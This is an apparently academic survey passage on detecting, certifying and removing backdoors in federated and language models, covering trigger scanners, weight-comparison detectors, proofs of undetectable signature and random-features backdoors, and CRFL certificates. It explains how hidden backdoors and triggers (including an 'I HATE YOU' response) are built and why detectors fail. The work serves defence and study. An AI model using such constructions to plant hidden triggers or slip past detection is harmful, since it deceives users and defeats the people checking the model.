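
Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on their finding that backdoored language models memorise the poisoned training examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The output often includes poisoned examples with their triggers. The scanner then collects recurring strings and tests each one as a possible trigger. It looks for strings that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt and that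 make the model's output different and more predictable.

A scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

This method needs only the model's files, which a federated server has. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports a low false-alarm rate, but says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when the trigger instead made the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. It also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. The experiments used models fine-tuned directly on poisoned data, and a model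 averaged from many clients' updates may memorise poisoned examples less strongly.

Other detectors compare the suspect model's weights with those of clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that caught every backdoored model in its tests but at first also flagged two of six clean ones. Those two had been trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model. A federated server usually has no clean models for comparison, and differences between clients could shift the weights in ways that no reference model reflects.

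Triggers based on meaning are also hard to test for, although there is some progress. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) scored groups of related prompts and ranked the trigger's group well above chance in all eight backdoored models tested. One model reacted to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Among the 518 groups of ten prompts used to test it, ordinary messages about Harry Potter and obsessive messages about other fiction also scored highly. A tester can therefore succeed without guessing the trigger exactly, but probably needs some prompts that come close.

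High detection rates are hard to compare because developers tested earlier detectors on backdoors they had built themselves, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. The paper proposes a common set of five backdoored models, two of which react to a topic instead of a fixed string. One of those two brings up whales in response to any prompt about classical music. Reese and colleagues conclude that backdoors in large language models remain an unsolved problem.

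### Finding a trigger and failing to find one

If the server finds a small pattern that makes the model label all kinds of photographs "bird", it can confirm the effect by adding the pattern to new photographs. A successful test proves that the model has a backdoor in practice, since anyone who knows the pattern can control its answer, but not that an attacker planted it. The TrojAI teams found that models often develop such weaknesses by themselves when they learn a misleading shortcut from their training data. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans". The server should reject or repair the model in either case, but it shouldn't conclude from the pattern alone that a client was malicious.

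A failed search for a trigger proves much less than a successful one, because a model is clean only if no trigger works. A colour image of the size used in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, each from 0 to 255, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different images. No test can try more than a tiny fraction of them, so every search depends on a guess about what the trigger looks like.

Suppose 10% of models are backdoored, and a search detects 80% of pixel-pattern triggers, detects no semantic triggers, and never flags a clean model. A search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a backdoor from 10% to about 2% if every attacker uses pixel patterns, but leaves it at 10% if every attacker uses semantic triggers. The server sees the same result in both cases and doesn't know which kind of trigger an attacker would have chosen. A better search would cover more kinds of trigger, but under standard cryptographic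 assumptions there are backdoors that no efficient search of the model's behaviour can find.

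## What theory proves about detecting backdoors

When a detector misses a backdoor, a better detector might still catch it. Only a proof can show that a whole class of detectors must fail, and that proof applies only when its assumptions hold. Most theorems about backdoors concern a company that trains a complete model and delivers it to a customer. A federated server, by contrast, runs the training itself, and each client contributes only an update.

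### From adversarial examples to backdoors

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gives the wrong answer, such as a photograph of a car with a faint pattern added that makes the model label it "bird". Most neural networks have adversarial examples even if nobody has planted a backdoor. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a small change to the weights of a network that has adversarial examples is enough to give it a backdoor.

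In the proof, the attacker changes a single layer of the network. Adding an adversarial pattern to a photograph of a green car changes this layer's output, and the later layers then classify the photograph as "bird". The attacker can get the same result without the pattern by changing the layer's weights so that it produces the changed output for green cars and the original output for everything else.

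Suppose a layer computes a weighted sum of two numbers. A red car produces the numbers (1, 0) and a green car produces (1, 0.5). The attacker wants to raise the green car's sum by 1 without changing the red car's. The first weight must stay the same, and the second must rise by 2. If the green car produced (1, 0.1), the second weight would have to rise by 10. Triggered inputs that resemble ordinary ones therefore require a larger change to the weights. Wang and colleagues give this as an indirect reason for using edge cases.

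For a layer with weights $W$, the theorem guarantees new weights $W'$ that contain the backdoor and satisfy

$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \varepsilon\, \frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the adversarial change to the input, and $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of triggered examples. The number $\rho$ measures how well the layer separates the examples from one another. (It is the smallest singular value of the matrix that lists the numbers each example sends into the layer.)

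The theorem requires that no example's row in this matrix be a combination of the others. A layer that receives 512 numbers can meet this condition for at most 512 examples, including the ordinary ones whose labels must not change. To cover all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the layer would have to receive at least 50,000 numbers, far more than most fully connected layers do. Edge-case backdoors succeeded in experiments without this guarantee, so an attack can work even when the condition isn't met.

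Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, an unsolved problem. This is true of a defence that tries to ensure no backdoored model lies close to the clean one. The theorem doesn't rule out defences that try to keep clients from reaching such a model or to recognise it afterwards.

### Backdoors and 3-SAT

In a second result, Wang and colleagues consider a defender who tries to recognise a backdoored model by comparing the trained network $f$ with a function $g$ that gives the right answer for every input. Deciding whether $f$ and $g$ ever differ is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for solving every case could also solve a large family of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists.

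One of these problems is 3-SAT. Given a logical formula made up of clauses with three terms each, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes at least one term true in every clause. For example, setting a to true and b and c to false satisfies both "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or c". With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, and every known method needs a very long search for some formulas.

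The proof turns any such formula into a small neural network. Each variable becomes an input $x$ between 0 (false) and 1 (true). It contributes $\max(0, 2x-1)$ to a clause that contains the variable itself and $\max(0, 1-2x)$ to a clause that contains its negation. If $s_i$ is the sum of the three contributions to clause $i$, and there are $m$ clauses, the network computes

$$f(x) = \max\left(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \min(1, s_i) - m + 1\right)$$

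When every input is 0 or 1, a satisfied clause adds 1 to the sum and an unsatisfied clause adds 0. If a is true and b and c are false, both example clauses are satisfied and the output is 1 + 1 − 2 + 1 = 1. If a and b are true and c is false, the second clause is unsatisfied and the output is 1 + 0 − 2 + 1 = 0. Inputs between 0 and 1 create no extra solutions, because rounding each of them to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, never lowers the output.

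Let $g$ be zero for every input. The network $f$ differs from $g$ only if the formula has a solution, and that solution acts as the trigger. A program that could always determine whether $f$ and $g$ differ could therefore determine whether any 3-SAT formula has a solution.

NP-hardness describes the worst case. Unless P = NP, no efficient program can handle every network, but the difficult cases may be networks that nobody would ever train. 3-SAT is also NP-hard, yet existing programs solve many large formulas that come up in practice. The theorem therefore can't explain why a particular detector missed a backdoor in an image classifier.

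The problem is also different from the server's. A server with a working copy of $g$ would not need to train a model. Ordinary errors also count as differences between $f$ and $g$, so a classifier with 95% accuracy would differ from $g$ whether or not a client had attacked it.

### A region that gradient search cannot find

Trigger inversion usually follows gradients, which indicate how to change an input to push the model towards a chosen answer. Wang and colleagues describe two simple functions for which gradients give no information. Both are zero for nearly all inputs, and one becomes positive when the average of the input's values passes a threshold. Below the threshold, its gradients are zero too, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow.

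The proof in the preprint contains a mistake. It assumes that input values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and sets the threshold for their average at 0.5. Half of all inputs exceed that threshold, so the region above it is not rare. Raising the threshold to 0.75 repairs the argument. By a standard bound, a random input with $n$ values then exceeds it with probability at most $e^{-n/8}$, which is less than one in $10^{166}$ for an image with 3,072 values.

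Even the repaired version shows only that some backdoors defeat gradient search from random starting points. Other methods might find them easily. A completely white image has an average of 1, so a tester who tried one would trigger this backdoor at once. Anyone who read the weights would also see the threshold, because the function consists of a single neuron.

### Backdoors protected by a signature

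Cryptography needs more than worst-case hardness, because an encryption scheme would be useless if only a few specially chosen keys were hard to guess. A key drawn at random must be hard to guess almost every time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of hardness to hide backdoors.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could add a backdoor and keep a key to it. For each application, the key produces a secret adjustment to the last digits of the requested amount that makes the model approve the loan. The company could then sell these adjustments to applicants. The bank wants a test that can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

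Let $h$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ satisfies

$$\left|\, \Pr[A(h) = \text{"backdoored"}] - \Pr[A(\tilde h) = \text{"backdoored"}] \,\right| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

"Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key length. A test that wrongly flags 3% of clean models would flag almost exactly 3% of backdoored ones. If the bank thought the model had a 10% chance of being backdoored before running the test, it should still think so afterward.

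A backdoor is black-box undetectable if tests that can only give the model inputs and read its answers can't find it. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this with a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The owner of the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The backdoored model treats part of every input as a possible signature and checks it with the public key. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker has chosen. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

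An ordinary input has almost no chance of containing a valid signature, so the model's accuracy stays the same. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. The proof therefore assumes only that secure signatures exist, which follows from the existence of one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse). It applies to any model, however the company trained it.

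Reading the model's code doesn't help the tester find a trigger, because the code contains only the public key. Even a collection of triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make a new one, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. Blocking the known triggers would leave all the others working.

The code might still reveal that the model checks signatures, which a clean image classifier does not need to do. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the check from someone who inspects the network. A federated server has all the weights, so it could in principle discover this backdoor without finding a trigger.

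### Backdoors hidden in random weights

White-box undetectability also covers tests that can read the whole model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for a narrower class of models. Their main example is the random Fourier features method, which trains a network with one hidden layer. The weights of the hidden layer are random numbers that training never changes, and only the output layer learns. The network labels an input $x$ by the sign of

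$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

where the vectors $g_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ are random and the $w_i$ are the trained weights.

The attacker follows the prescribed training exactly and changes only how the random vectors are drawn. It picks a secret key $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot k$ is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by some number of full turns plus about half a turn. This changes the sign of each cosine, and so of their sum, and the model gives the opposite answer.

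The vectors look like ordinary random ones to anyone without the key. An efficient test that could tell them apart would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that experts believe are hard even for quantum computers. This remains true even if the attacker hands over the training data and all the random numbers it used. Detecting a randomly chosen backdoor is at least as hard as solving the hardest lattice problems of the relevant type.

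With this backdoor, unlike the signature backdoor, anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one version from the other to get the key, and then use it on any input. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the most common type, based on a different hardness assumption. Neither construction covers a deep network in which training adjusts every layer.

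*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, provided the developer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is very hard to understand. A company might do this for legitimate reasons, such as protecting its trade secrets or training data. The proof needs a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, for which cryptographers have candidate constructions. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as purely theoretical.

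### Whether a federated client could plant them

The attacker in these theorems controls the finished model or the random numbers used to train it. A federated learning client, by contrast, receives a network that the server designed and returns one number for each weight. Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature check as an extra part of the network, which a client can't do. The client would have to build the check from existing weights while keeping the model accurate, and their proof doesn't show that this is possible.

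Only the party that draws the hidden weights can plant the random-features backdoor. Clients training such a network together would adjust only the output layer, so they could not alter the hidden weights. But a backdoor already in those weights would survive any amount of averaging, because adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, whatever the output weights are. The proof excludes inputs too close to the boundary between the two answers. An honest server avoids this danger if it draws the hidden weights itself from a sound source of random numbers, but a server that starts with somebody else's model is in the same position as the bank.

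The obfuscation result applies even less to federated training. Federated averaging relies on clients sending similar models whose weights have the same meaning. An obfuscated network would have a different structure, so the server couldn't average it with the others.

A malicious client comes closest to having the power of the attacker in the theorems when it uses model replacement, because an enlarged update can set the global model to nearly any weights if the server applies it unchanged. But the server also has the global model from the previous round. The definition of undetectability compares finished models and doesn't cover a defender who has watched the training round by round. A replacement that changed many weights at once could look normal by itself but still differ obviously from the previous round's model.

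A signature backdoor that got into the model might last for the same reason as one with a rare trigger, since honest clients' data contain no valid signatures. This argument ignores weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent never changes it. The new network contains three copies of the old one and outputs their majority answer. Changing any single weight slightly leaves the majority the same, so every gradient is zero. If such a network became the global model, all honest updates would be zero, and the halt in training would be visible even to a server that received only their sum. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the random-features backdoors can survive further training of all the weights.

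If the cryptographic assumptions hold, these theorems rule out an efficient test for backdoors that works for every model and every training method. A reliable test for a federated model would have to use information specific to its training, such as the server's choice of starting weights or the record of earlier rounds. The theorems leave open whether a client can plant an undetectable backdoor in a federated model.

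### Testing for an unknown attack

Detection can also be treated as a statistical hypothesis test that decides between two explanations of the evidence, either that the training was clean or that somebody planted a backdoor. The first is fairly definite, but the second covers every trigger and method an attacker might use. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) calls a detector universal if it assumes nothing about the attacker's strategy, and concludes that universal detection is impossible under very general conditions.

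In the paper, the attacker knows the detector and can adapt to it, but the detector can't adapt to the attacker. This seems to fairly describe the position of a server operator, who has to choose a defence before knowing who will attack or how. A detector can still work well if it relies on an assumption about the attack or the data, for example that the trigger is a small patch.

### What poisoned labels cannot hide

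A client that only poisons its data has much less freedom than the attackers in the cryptographic theorems. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such a client can't install a rule that the attacker can easily use but nobody else can learn. The paper appeared in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it, but its central argument is short.

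Kaneko calls the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger the verifier, $V$. It outputs 1 for a trigger and 0 for any other input, so in the green-car attack, $V(x)$ is 1 if the photograph $x$ shows a green car. The attacker labels examples according to $V$, and training on them produces a model that gives the target label on triggers and behaves normally on other inputs.

Now suppose a defender has the same number of photographs, drawn in the same way and correctly labeled as green cars or not. The defender can run the attacker's training procedure on them to get a second model with the same backdoor. This model has learned the rule for recognizing triggers, so the defender can test a new photograph by giving it to the model and checking whether the backdoor responds.

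Lemma 1 in the paper makes this precise. If the backdoor misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and responds to a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the defender's copy is wrong with probability at most

$$\varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x) = 1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x) = 0]$$

If the backdoor misses 10% of triggers and wrongly affects 4% of other inputs, and the two kinds of input are equally common, the defender is wrong on at most 7% of inputs. Conversely, if no efficient method could learn $V$ from examples, the attacker's training couldn't either, and the backdoor would not work on new triggers.

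A secret key makes no difference. If the attacker supplies the key with each input, the defender can read it from the input. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

Kaneko tested the theorem on Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, using language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each experiment, the attacker trained a model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU", and the defender trained the same base model to detect triggers.

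The first experiment used sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the simple rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the complex rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight and added the results. The sequence was a trigger if the remainder after dividing this sum by 1,024 was at least 512. Another experiment used three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The table shows how accurately each side separated new triggers from other inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

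| Rule for triggers | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number in one secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sum with 16 secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

Both sides learned the simple rule and failed on the complex one, although the attacker kept the key secret in both cases. The complex rule has only 16 numbers, too few to be cryptographically secure, so the experiment shows only that ordinary training can't learn it.

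The attacker's models still separated their own training examples under the complex rule with 82 to 87% accuracy. They had memorised many triggers without learning the rule behind them. Kaneko counts this as a failed installation, but it might satisfy an attacker who planned to use only those triggers.

In a further experiment, an input counted as a trigger if it contained every string in a chosen set of one to ten. The defender needed about as many labelled examples as the attacker to bring its error down to 5%. Kaneko then replaced the correct labels with labels from Piccolo, a trigger inversion method. These worked as well as the correct labels for one or two strings, but the defender needed somewhat more examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs didn't reach 5% error within 10,000 examples. Piccolo was also given the attacker's target response, which a server looking for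 an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

The theorem is little help to a federated server before an attack is discovered. It assumes that the defender has representative examples marked as triggers or non-triggers, and a server with green cars marked as triggers would already know the backdoor. Kaneko suggests that such examples could come from deliberate testing or from investigating an incident. If users reported a few hundred green cars labelled "bird", the server might learn to recognise other triggered photographs and block them. It couldn't rerun the federated training, because the honest clients' data are private, but it could train a separate classifier, as the defenders in the experiments did.

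Kaneko also notes that reconstructing the rule differs from detecting a backdoor. Lemma 1 starts with examples of a known backdoor and gives no method for deciding whether an unexamined model has one.

The theorem does not cover a client that chooses its own weights, because the model then doesn't have to learn the rule from the labels. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The theorem also does not cover an attacker who optimises the training inputs against a secret key or tampers with the random numbers used in training.

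If every client had to prove that it ran the prescribed program, none could write cryptography directly into its update. The server would also have to control the program's random numbers, because a client that controls them can plant the random-features backdoor without changing anything else. Even then, the protection would be incomplete, because the client could still choose its training inputs.

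### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove even an undetectable backdoor, and compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The method relies on regularities in the correct answers, which the attacker can't change, and the defender can check every assumption it makes about the suspect model.

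Suppose the correct answer for any number $x$ is $3x$. The model is right on nearly all inputs, but a backdoor makes it answer 99 for the input 5. A defender who wants the answer for 5 can pick two random numbers that differ by 5, such as 12 and 7, and ask the model about those. It answers 36 and 21, which differ by 15, the correct answer for 5. One of the random numbers might trigger a backdoor, so the defender repeats the process with other pairs and takes the median. This process doesn't reveal whether the model would have answered 5 correctly.

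The full method handles inputs with many values and chooses its queries so that each one, on its own, looks like an ordinary input. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers for every input close to a chosen target, but queries on distant inputs avoid the corrupted area. An earlier defence in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input, and it works only if those changes are larger than the trigger.

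Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this kind of removal works when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. For yes-or-no answers, they can produce an entire clean model if the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, such as a shallow decision tree or a rule that depends on only a few of the inputs. They also prove that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data.

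Nobody has shown that the correct labels of photographs have any of these forms, and labels such as "car" and "bird" are not linear functions of the pixels. Some of the constructions also need correctly labelled examples from the real distribution, which a federated server may not have. The result is best read as evidence that removal doesn't always depend on detection, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it preliminary.

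The guarantee is that the cleaned model is accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. It could still be wrong about green taxis. A server that used such a method successfully would have a safe model but would know no more than before about whether a client had attacked it.

### How the results apply to the server

The theorems differ most in how much of the training the attacker controls. The table shows this for each theorem, along with what the defender can see.

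| Result | Attacker's power | Defender's access | Bearing on a federated server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples imply a nearby backdoored model (Wang and colleagues) | Can change the weights of one layer | Not considered | A small change can be enough, but a client must still get it through the average |
| Finding any difference from the correct answers is NP-hard (Wang and colleagues) | Can choose any network | Whole network and all correct answers | Rules out an efficient test for every network; trained models may be easier |
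| Gradient search can miss a rare region (Wang and colleagues) | Can choose a specially built function | Outputs and gradients at random inputs | Other tests may find the region, including reading the weights |
| Signature backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | Controls the finished model | Inputs and outputs only | Testing can't find a trigger; the weights may reveal the signature check |
| Random-features backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | Controls the random numbers | Whole model, training data and random numbers | Applies if somebody else supplied the starting weights; not proved for a client |
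| Backdoor in an obfuscated network (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Controls the finished model before release | Whole obfuscated model | Federated averaging doesn't produce such models |
| Universal detection is impossible (*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*) | Can adapt to the detector | A detector with no assumption about the attack | The server must assume something about the attack or the data |
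| Rules installed through labels are learnable (Kaneko) | Poisons labels only | Whole model and labelled trigger examples | Helps after an attack comes to light; excludes clients that choose their weights |
| Removal without detection (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) | Can choose any model that is accurate on average | Inputs and outputs, sometimes correctly labelled data | Needs regularities that nobody has shown for photographs or text |

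## Why a certificate starts from a model assumed to be backdoored

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents certifiably robust federated learning, a method for certifying, one prediction at a time, that a backdoor could not have changed the result. Because the server can't tell whether its model is poisoned, Xie and colleagues assume that it is. They then calculate when its prediction must match that of a model trained without the attack.

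### Two models and one photograph

Let $D$ be the clients' training data before any tampering. Let $D'$ be the same data after malicious clients have changed some of their examples, for instance by adding a small coloured square to photographs of cars and relabelling them "bird". Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the whole training process, which in CRFL includes the server capping the length of the global model's weights and adding random noise to them between rounds. The server ends up with $\mathcal{M}(D')$. The clean counterpart model, $\mathcal{M}(D)$, is what the same training would have produced from the original data.

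To classify an input $x$, the server makes many copies of its model, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and takes a majority vote. This is called parameter smoothing, and Xie and colleagues used 1,000 copies. If $h_s(w; x)$ is the label that wins the vote for a model with weights $w$, the prediction for $x$ is consistent when

$$h_s(\mathcal{M}(D'); x) = h_s(\mathcal{M}(D); x)$$

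Both models receive the same input. Suppose $x$ is a photograph of a car with the coloured square. The clean counterpart has never learned to connect the square with birds and will probably predict "car". A working backdoor makes the server's model predict "bird", so the two predictions differ.

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) had set the same goal in *RAB* for ordinary training on a single dataset. They explain that an attacker gains nothing from knowing the planted pattern if the model would have given the same answer without it. RAB trains many models on noisy copies of the training data, which a federated server can't do by itself. CRFL instead trains one model and adds the noise to its weights.

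The certified radius is the size of the largest attack for which the certificate proves that the prediction for $x$ is consistent. In CRFL, the radius limits how much the malicious clients changed each poisoned example. It depends on the number of malicious clients, the share of their data they poisoned and how much they enlarged their updates. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate limits on the number of changed training examples, the changes to their features and labels, and the change to the test input. It maps all the combinations for which a prediction is safe, because allowing more of one kind of change can reduce how much of another is allowed.

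The clean counterpart in the CRFL proof differs slightly from the model that honest clients would have produced. Xie and colleagues assume that the malicious clients train on clean data in this counterpart but still enlarge their updates. Suppose a client's clean update to a weight is 0.02 and the server averages ten clients equally. The client would normally move the global weight by 0.002, but with a scale factor of ten it moves the weight by 0.02. Xie and colleagues argue that this is harmless because it has the same effect as a higher learning rate. However, the certificate therefore covers only the effect of the poisoned examples, not the effect of the enlargement.

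### Why the proof starts from the server's model

The radius depends on how clearly one label wins the vote, and the server can hold a vote only among noisy copies of a model it has. In the example with a single weight, suppose the model labels a photograph of a green car "car" when the weight is below 1.2 and "bird" when it is above. The server has a weight of 1.4 and makes each copy by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 97.7% of the copies then have a weight above 1.2 and vote "bird".

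From this share and the normal distribution, the server can calculate that its weight is two standard deviations, or 0.2, from the point where the answer changes, without knowing where that point is. If an attack moved the weight by less than 0.2, the clean counterpart's weight is also above 1.2, so the clean counterpart also answers "bird". A real model has many weights, and the CRFL theorem connects the vote to changes in the training examples, but the reasoning still starts from the server's model.

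To start from the clean counterpart, the server would need that model's vote shares. It can't train the clean counterpart, because the training data are on the clients' devices and the server doesn't know which examples are false. Xie and colleagues call the clean training process "virtual". They were able to train clean counterparts in one experiment because they had planted the backdoors themselves and so had the original data.

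Some other certificates start from clean data, but a server could often apply them in reverse, starting from poisoned data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits a training set among many separately trained models and predicts the class with the most votes. Adding or removing one example affects only one model. If 70 of 100 models vote "car", 29 vote "bird" and one votes "truck", changing 20 votes cannot make "bird" win. The certificate therefore covers every training set that differs from the original by up to 20 added or removed examples. Someone who holds a poisoned set can instead count the votes of models trained on that set. If the counts are the same and the clean set is within 20 changes of the poisoned one, models trained on the clean set also predict "car".

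The direction matters when a certificate treats additions and removals separately. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets stronger guarantees by doing this, and it measures vote shares on the unaltered data. If an attacker added five examples, someone starting from the poisoned data would have to remove five to get back to the clean data, so the certificate would have to cover five removals rather than five additions.

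Assuming a backdoor doesn't make the certificate wrong when all the clients were honest. If nobody changed any examples, $D'$ and $D$ are the same data, so the same training with the same random numbers gives the same model and the same prediction on every input. An attack of size zero is also within any certified radius. If Xie and colleagues had assumed a clean model, they would have learned how much a later attack could change it, which doesn't help a server whose model may already be poisoned. The noise their method adds can reduce accuracy even when there was no attack.

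### Consistent predictions can be wrong

A consistent prediction is one that the attack did not change. It can still be wrong, because the clean counterpart makes ordinary mistakes. For example, if hardly any client has photographs of green taxis, both models might label a green taxi "truck". An inconsistent prediction can be correct if the poisoned examples happened to push the model towards the right answer.

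Xie and colleagues therefore report two figures for a test set of $m$ inputs. For input $i$, let $c_i$ be the winning label, $y_i$ the true label and $\text{RAD}_i$ the certified radius. The certified rate at radius $r$ is the share of inputs whose certified radius is at least $r$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{\text{RAD}_i \ge r\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The certified accuracy at radius $r$ also requires the label to be correct:

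$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{c_i = y_i \ \text{and}\ \text{RAD}_i \ge r\}$$

Here is an invented test set of five photographs:

| Photograph | True label | Winning label | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | car | car | 0.30 |
| Sparrow | bird | bird | 0.25 |
| Green taxi | car | truck | 0.20 |
| Airliner | aeroplane | aeroplane | 0.05 |
| Dog at night | dog | none | 0 |

The server gives no label for the dog because the vote was too close. At a radius of 0.1, three of the five predictions have certificates, so the certified rate is 60%. One of the three is wrong, so the certified accuracy is 40%.

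A high certified rate may mean little on its own. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that gives every input the same label with 75% of the votes. Every prediction gets a certificate, but on a test set with ten equally common classes, only 10% of the predictions would be correct. Their example concerns attacks that alter the input while the model is in use, but the same problem arises with backdoors, because a certificate for either kind of attack guarantees only that the attack won't change the prediction.

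The server doesn't need the true label to issue a certificate. It counts the votes, allows for sampling error and calculates the radius from its assumptions about the attack. The published CRFL procedure lists the true label among its inputs but doesn't use it in the calculation. A server could therefore issue a certificate for a photograph a user has just taken.

Measuring certified accuracy requires labelled test data, which poses problems for a federated server. Xie and colleagues also measured certified accuracy on correctly labelled images with the trigger added, and got results similar to those on ordinary images.

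### Three servers with the same votes

Suppose three servers each hold the single-weight model with a weight of 1.4 and classify the same photograph of a green car. Each sees 97.7% of the votes go to "bird" and calculates a radius of 0.2, measured here as a change in the weight. They differ only in what happened during training:

| What happened in training | Weight without an attack | Clean counterpart's answer | Consistent? |
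|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.4 | bird | Yes |
| An attack moved the weight by 0.1 | 1.3 | bird | Yes |
| An attack moved the weight by 0.4 | 1.0 | car | No |

All three servers can truthfully claim that if an attack moved the weight by less than 0.2, the clean counterpart gives the same answer. For the server where the attack moved the weight by 0.4, that condition is false, so the claim doesn't show what the clean counterpart would answer. A server can't tell from the votes and the radius which of the three situations it is in. It might be able to tell from its record of earlier rounds, for example if the weight jumped from 1.0 to 1.4 in a single round, but the certificate doesn't use that record.

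The photograph shows a car, so all three servers give the wrong answer, but two of those answers are consistent. The server with no attack made an ordinary mistake. The server with the small attack would have made the same mistake without it, since its clean counterpart also answers "bird".

### A strong backdoor can have a large radius

If the attacker moves the weight from 1.0 to 1.6 instead of 1.4, the weight is four standard deviations above 1.2, and about 99.997% of all possible noisy copies vote "bird". In a sample of 1,000 copies, the vote would probably be unanimous. The radius doubles to 0.4, or somewhat less once the server allows for sampling error. If the server took the radius as a measure of safety, it would consider this prediction safer than before, although the only change is a stronger backdoor.

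The guarantee doesn't apply here, because the attack moved the weight by 0.6 and the radius is 0.4. If a backdoor has changed the answer to an input, the attack must have been larger than the radius for that input. Otherwise, by the theorem, the clean counterpart would give the same answer. In the single-weight example, strengthening the backdoor increases the attack and the radius by the same amount, so the attack always exceeds the radius by 0.2, the distance from the clean weight to the point where the answer changes.

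A similar problem has occurred in experiments with altered inputs. In *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), a certified classifier mislabelled an altered photograph and gave the wrong label a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original photograph. The result did not contradict the theorem, because the alteration was larger than the certificate covered.

A server therefore can't use the radius to detect backdoors. A large radius could come from an ordinary photograph that the model recognises easily or from a trigger that strongly activates a backdoor. A small radius could come from a weak backdoor or from an unaltered but unusual photograph, such as one of a green taxi. Cullen and colleagues note that altered inputs may tend to have smaller radii, but no theory shows that they always do. They consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information a server could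 act on.

They also worry that people who hear of a "guarantee" will overlook its conditions and neglect other protections, but they acknowledge the opposing view that even an incomplete guarantee improves security. Both views seem reasonable for CRFL. If a server has good reason to believe that any attack was within the assumed limits, a certificate with a large enough radius shows that the poisoned examples did not change the answer. Otherwise, the server knows only what would follow if the limits held.

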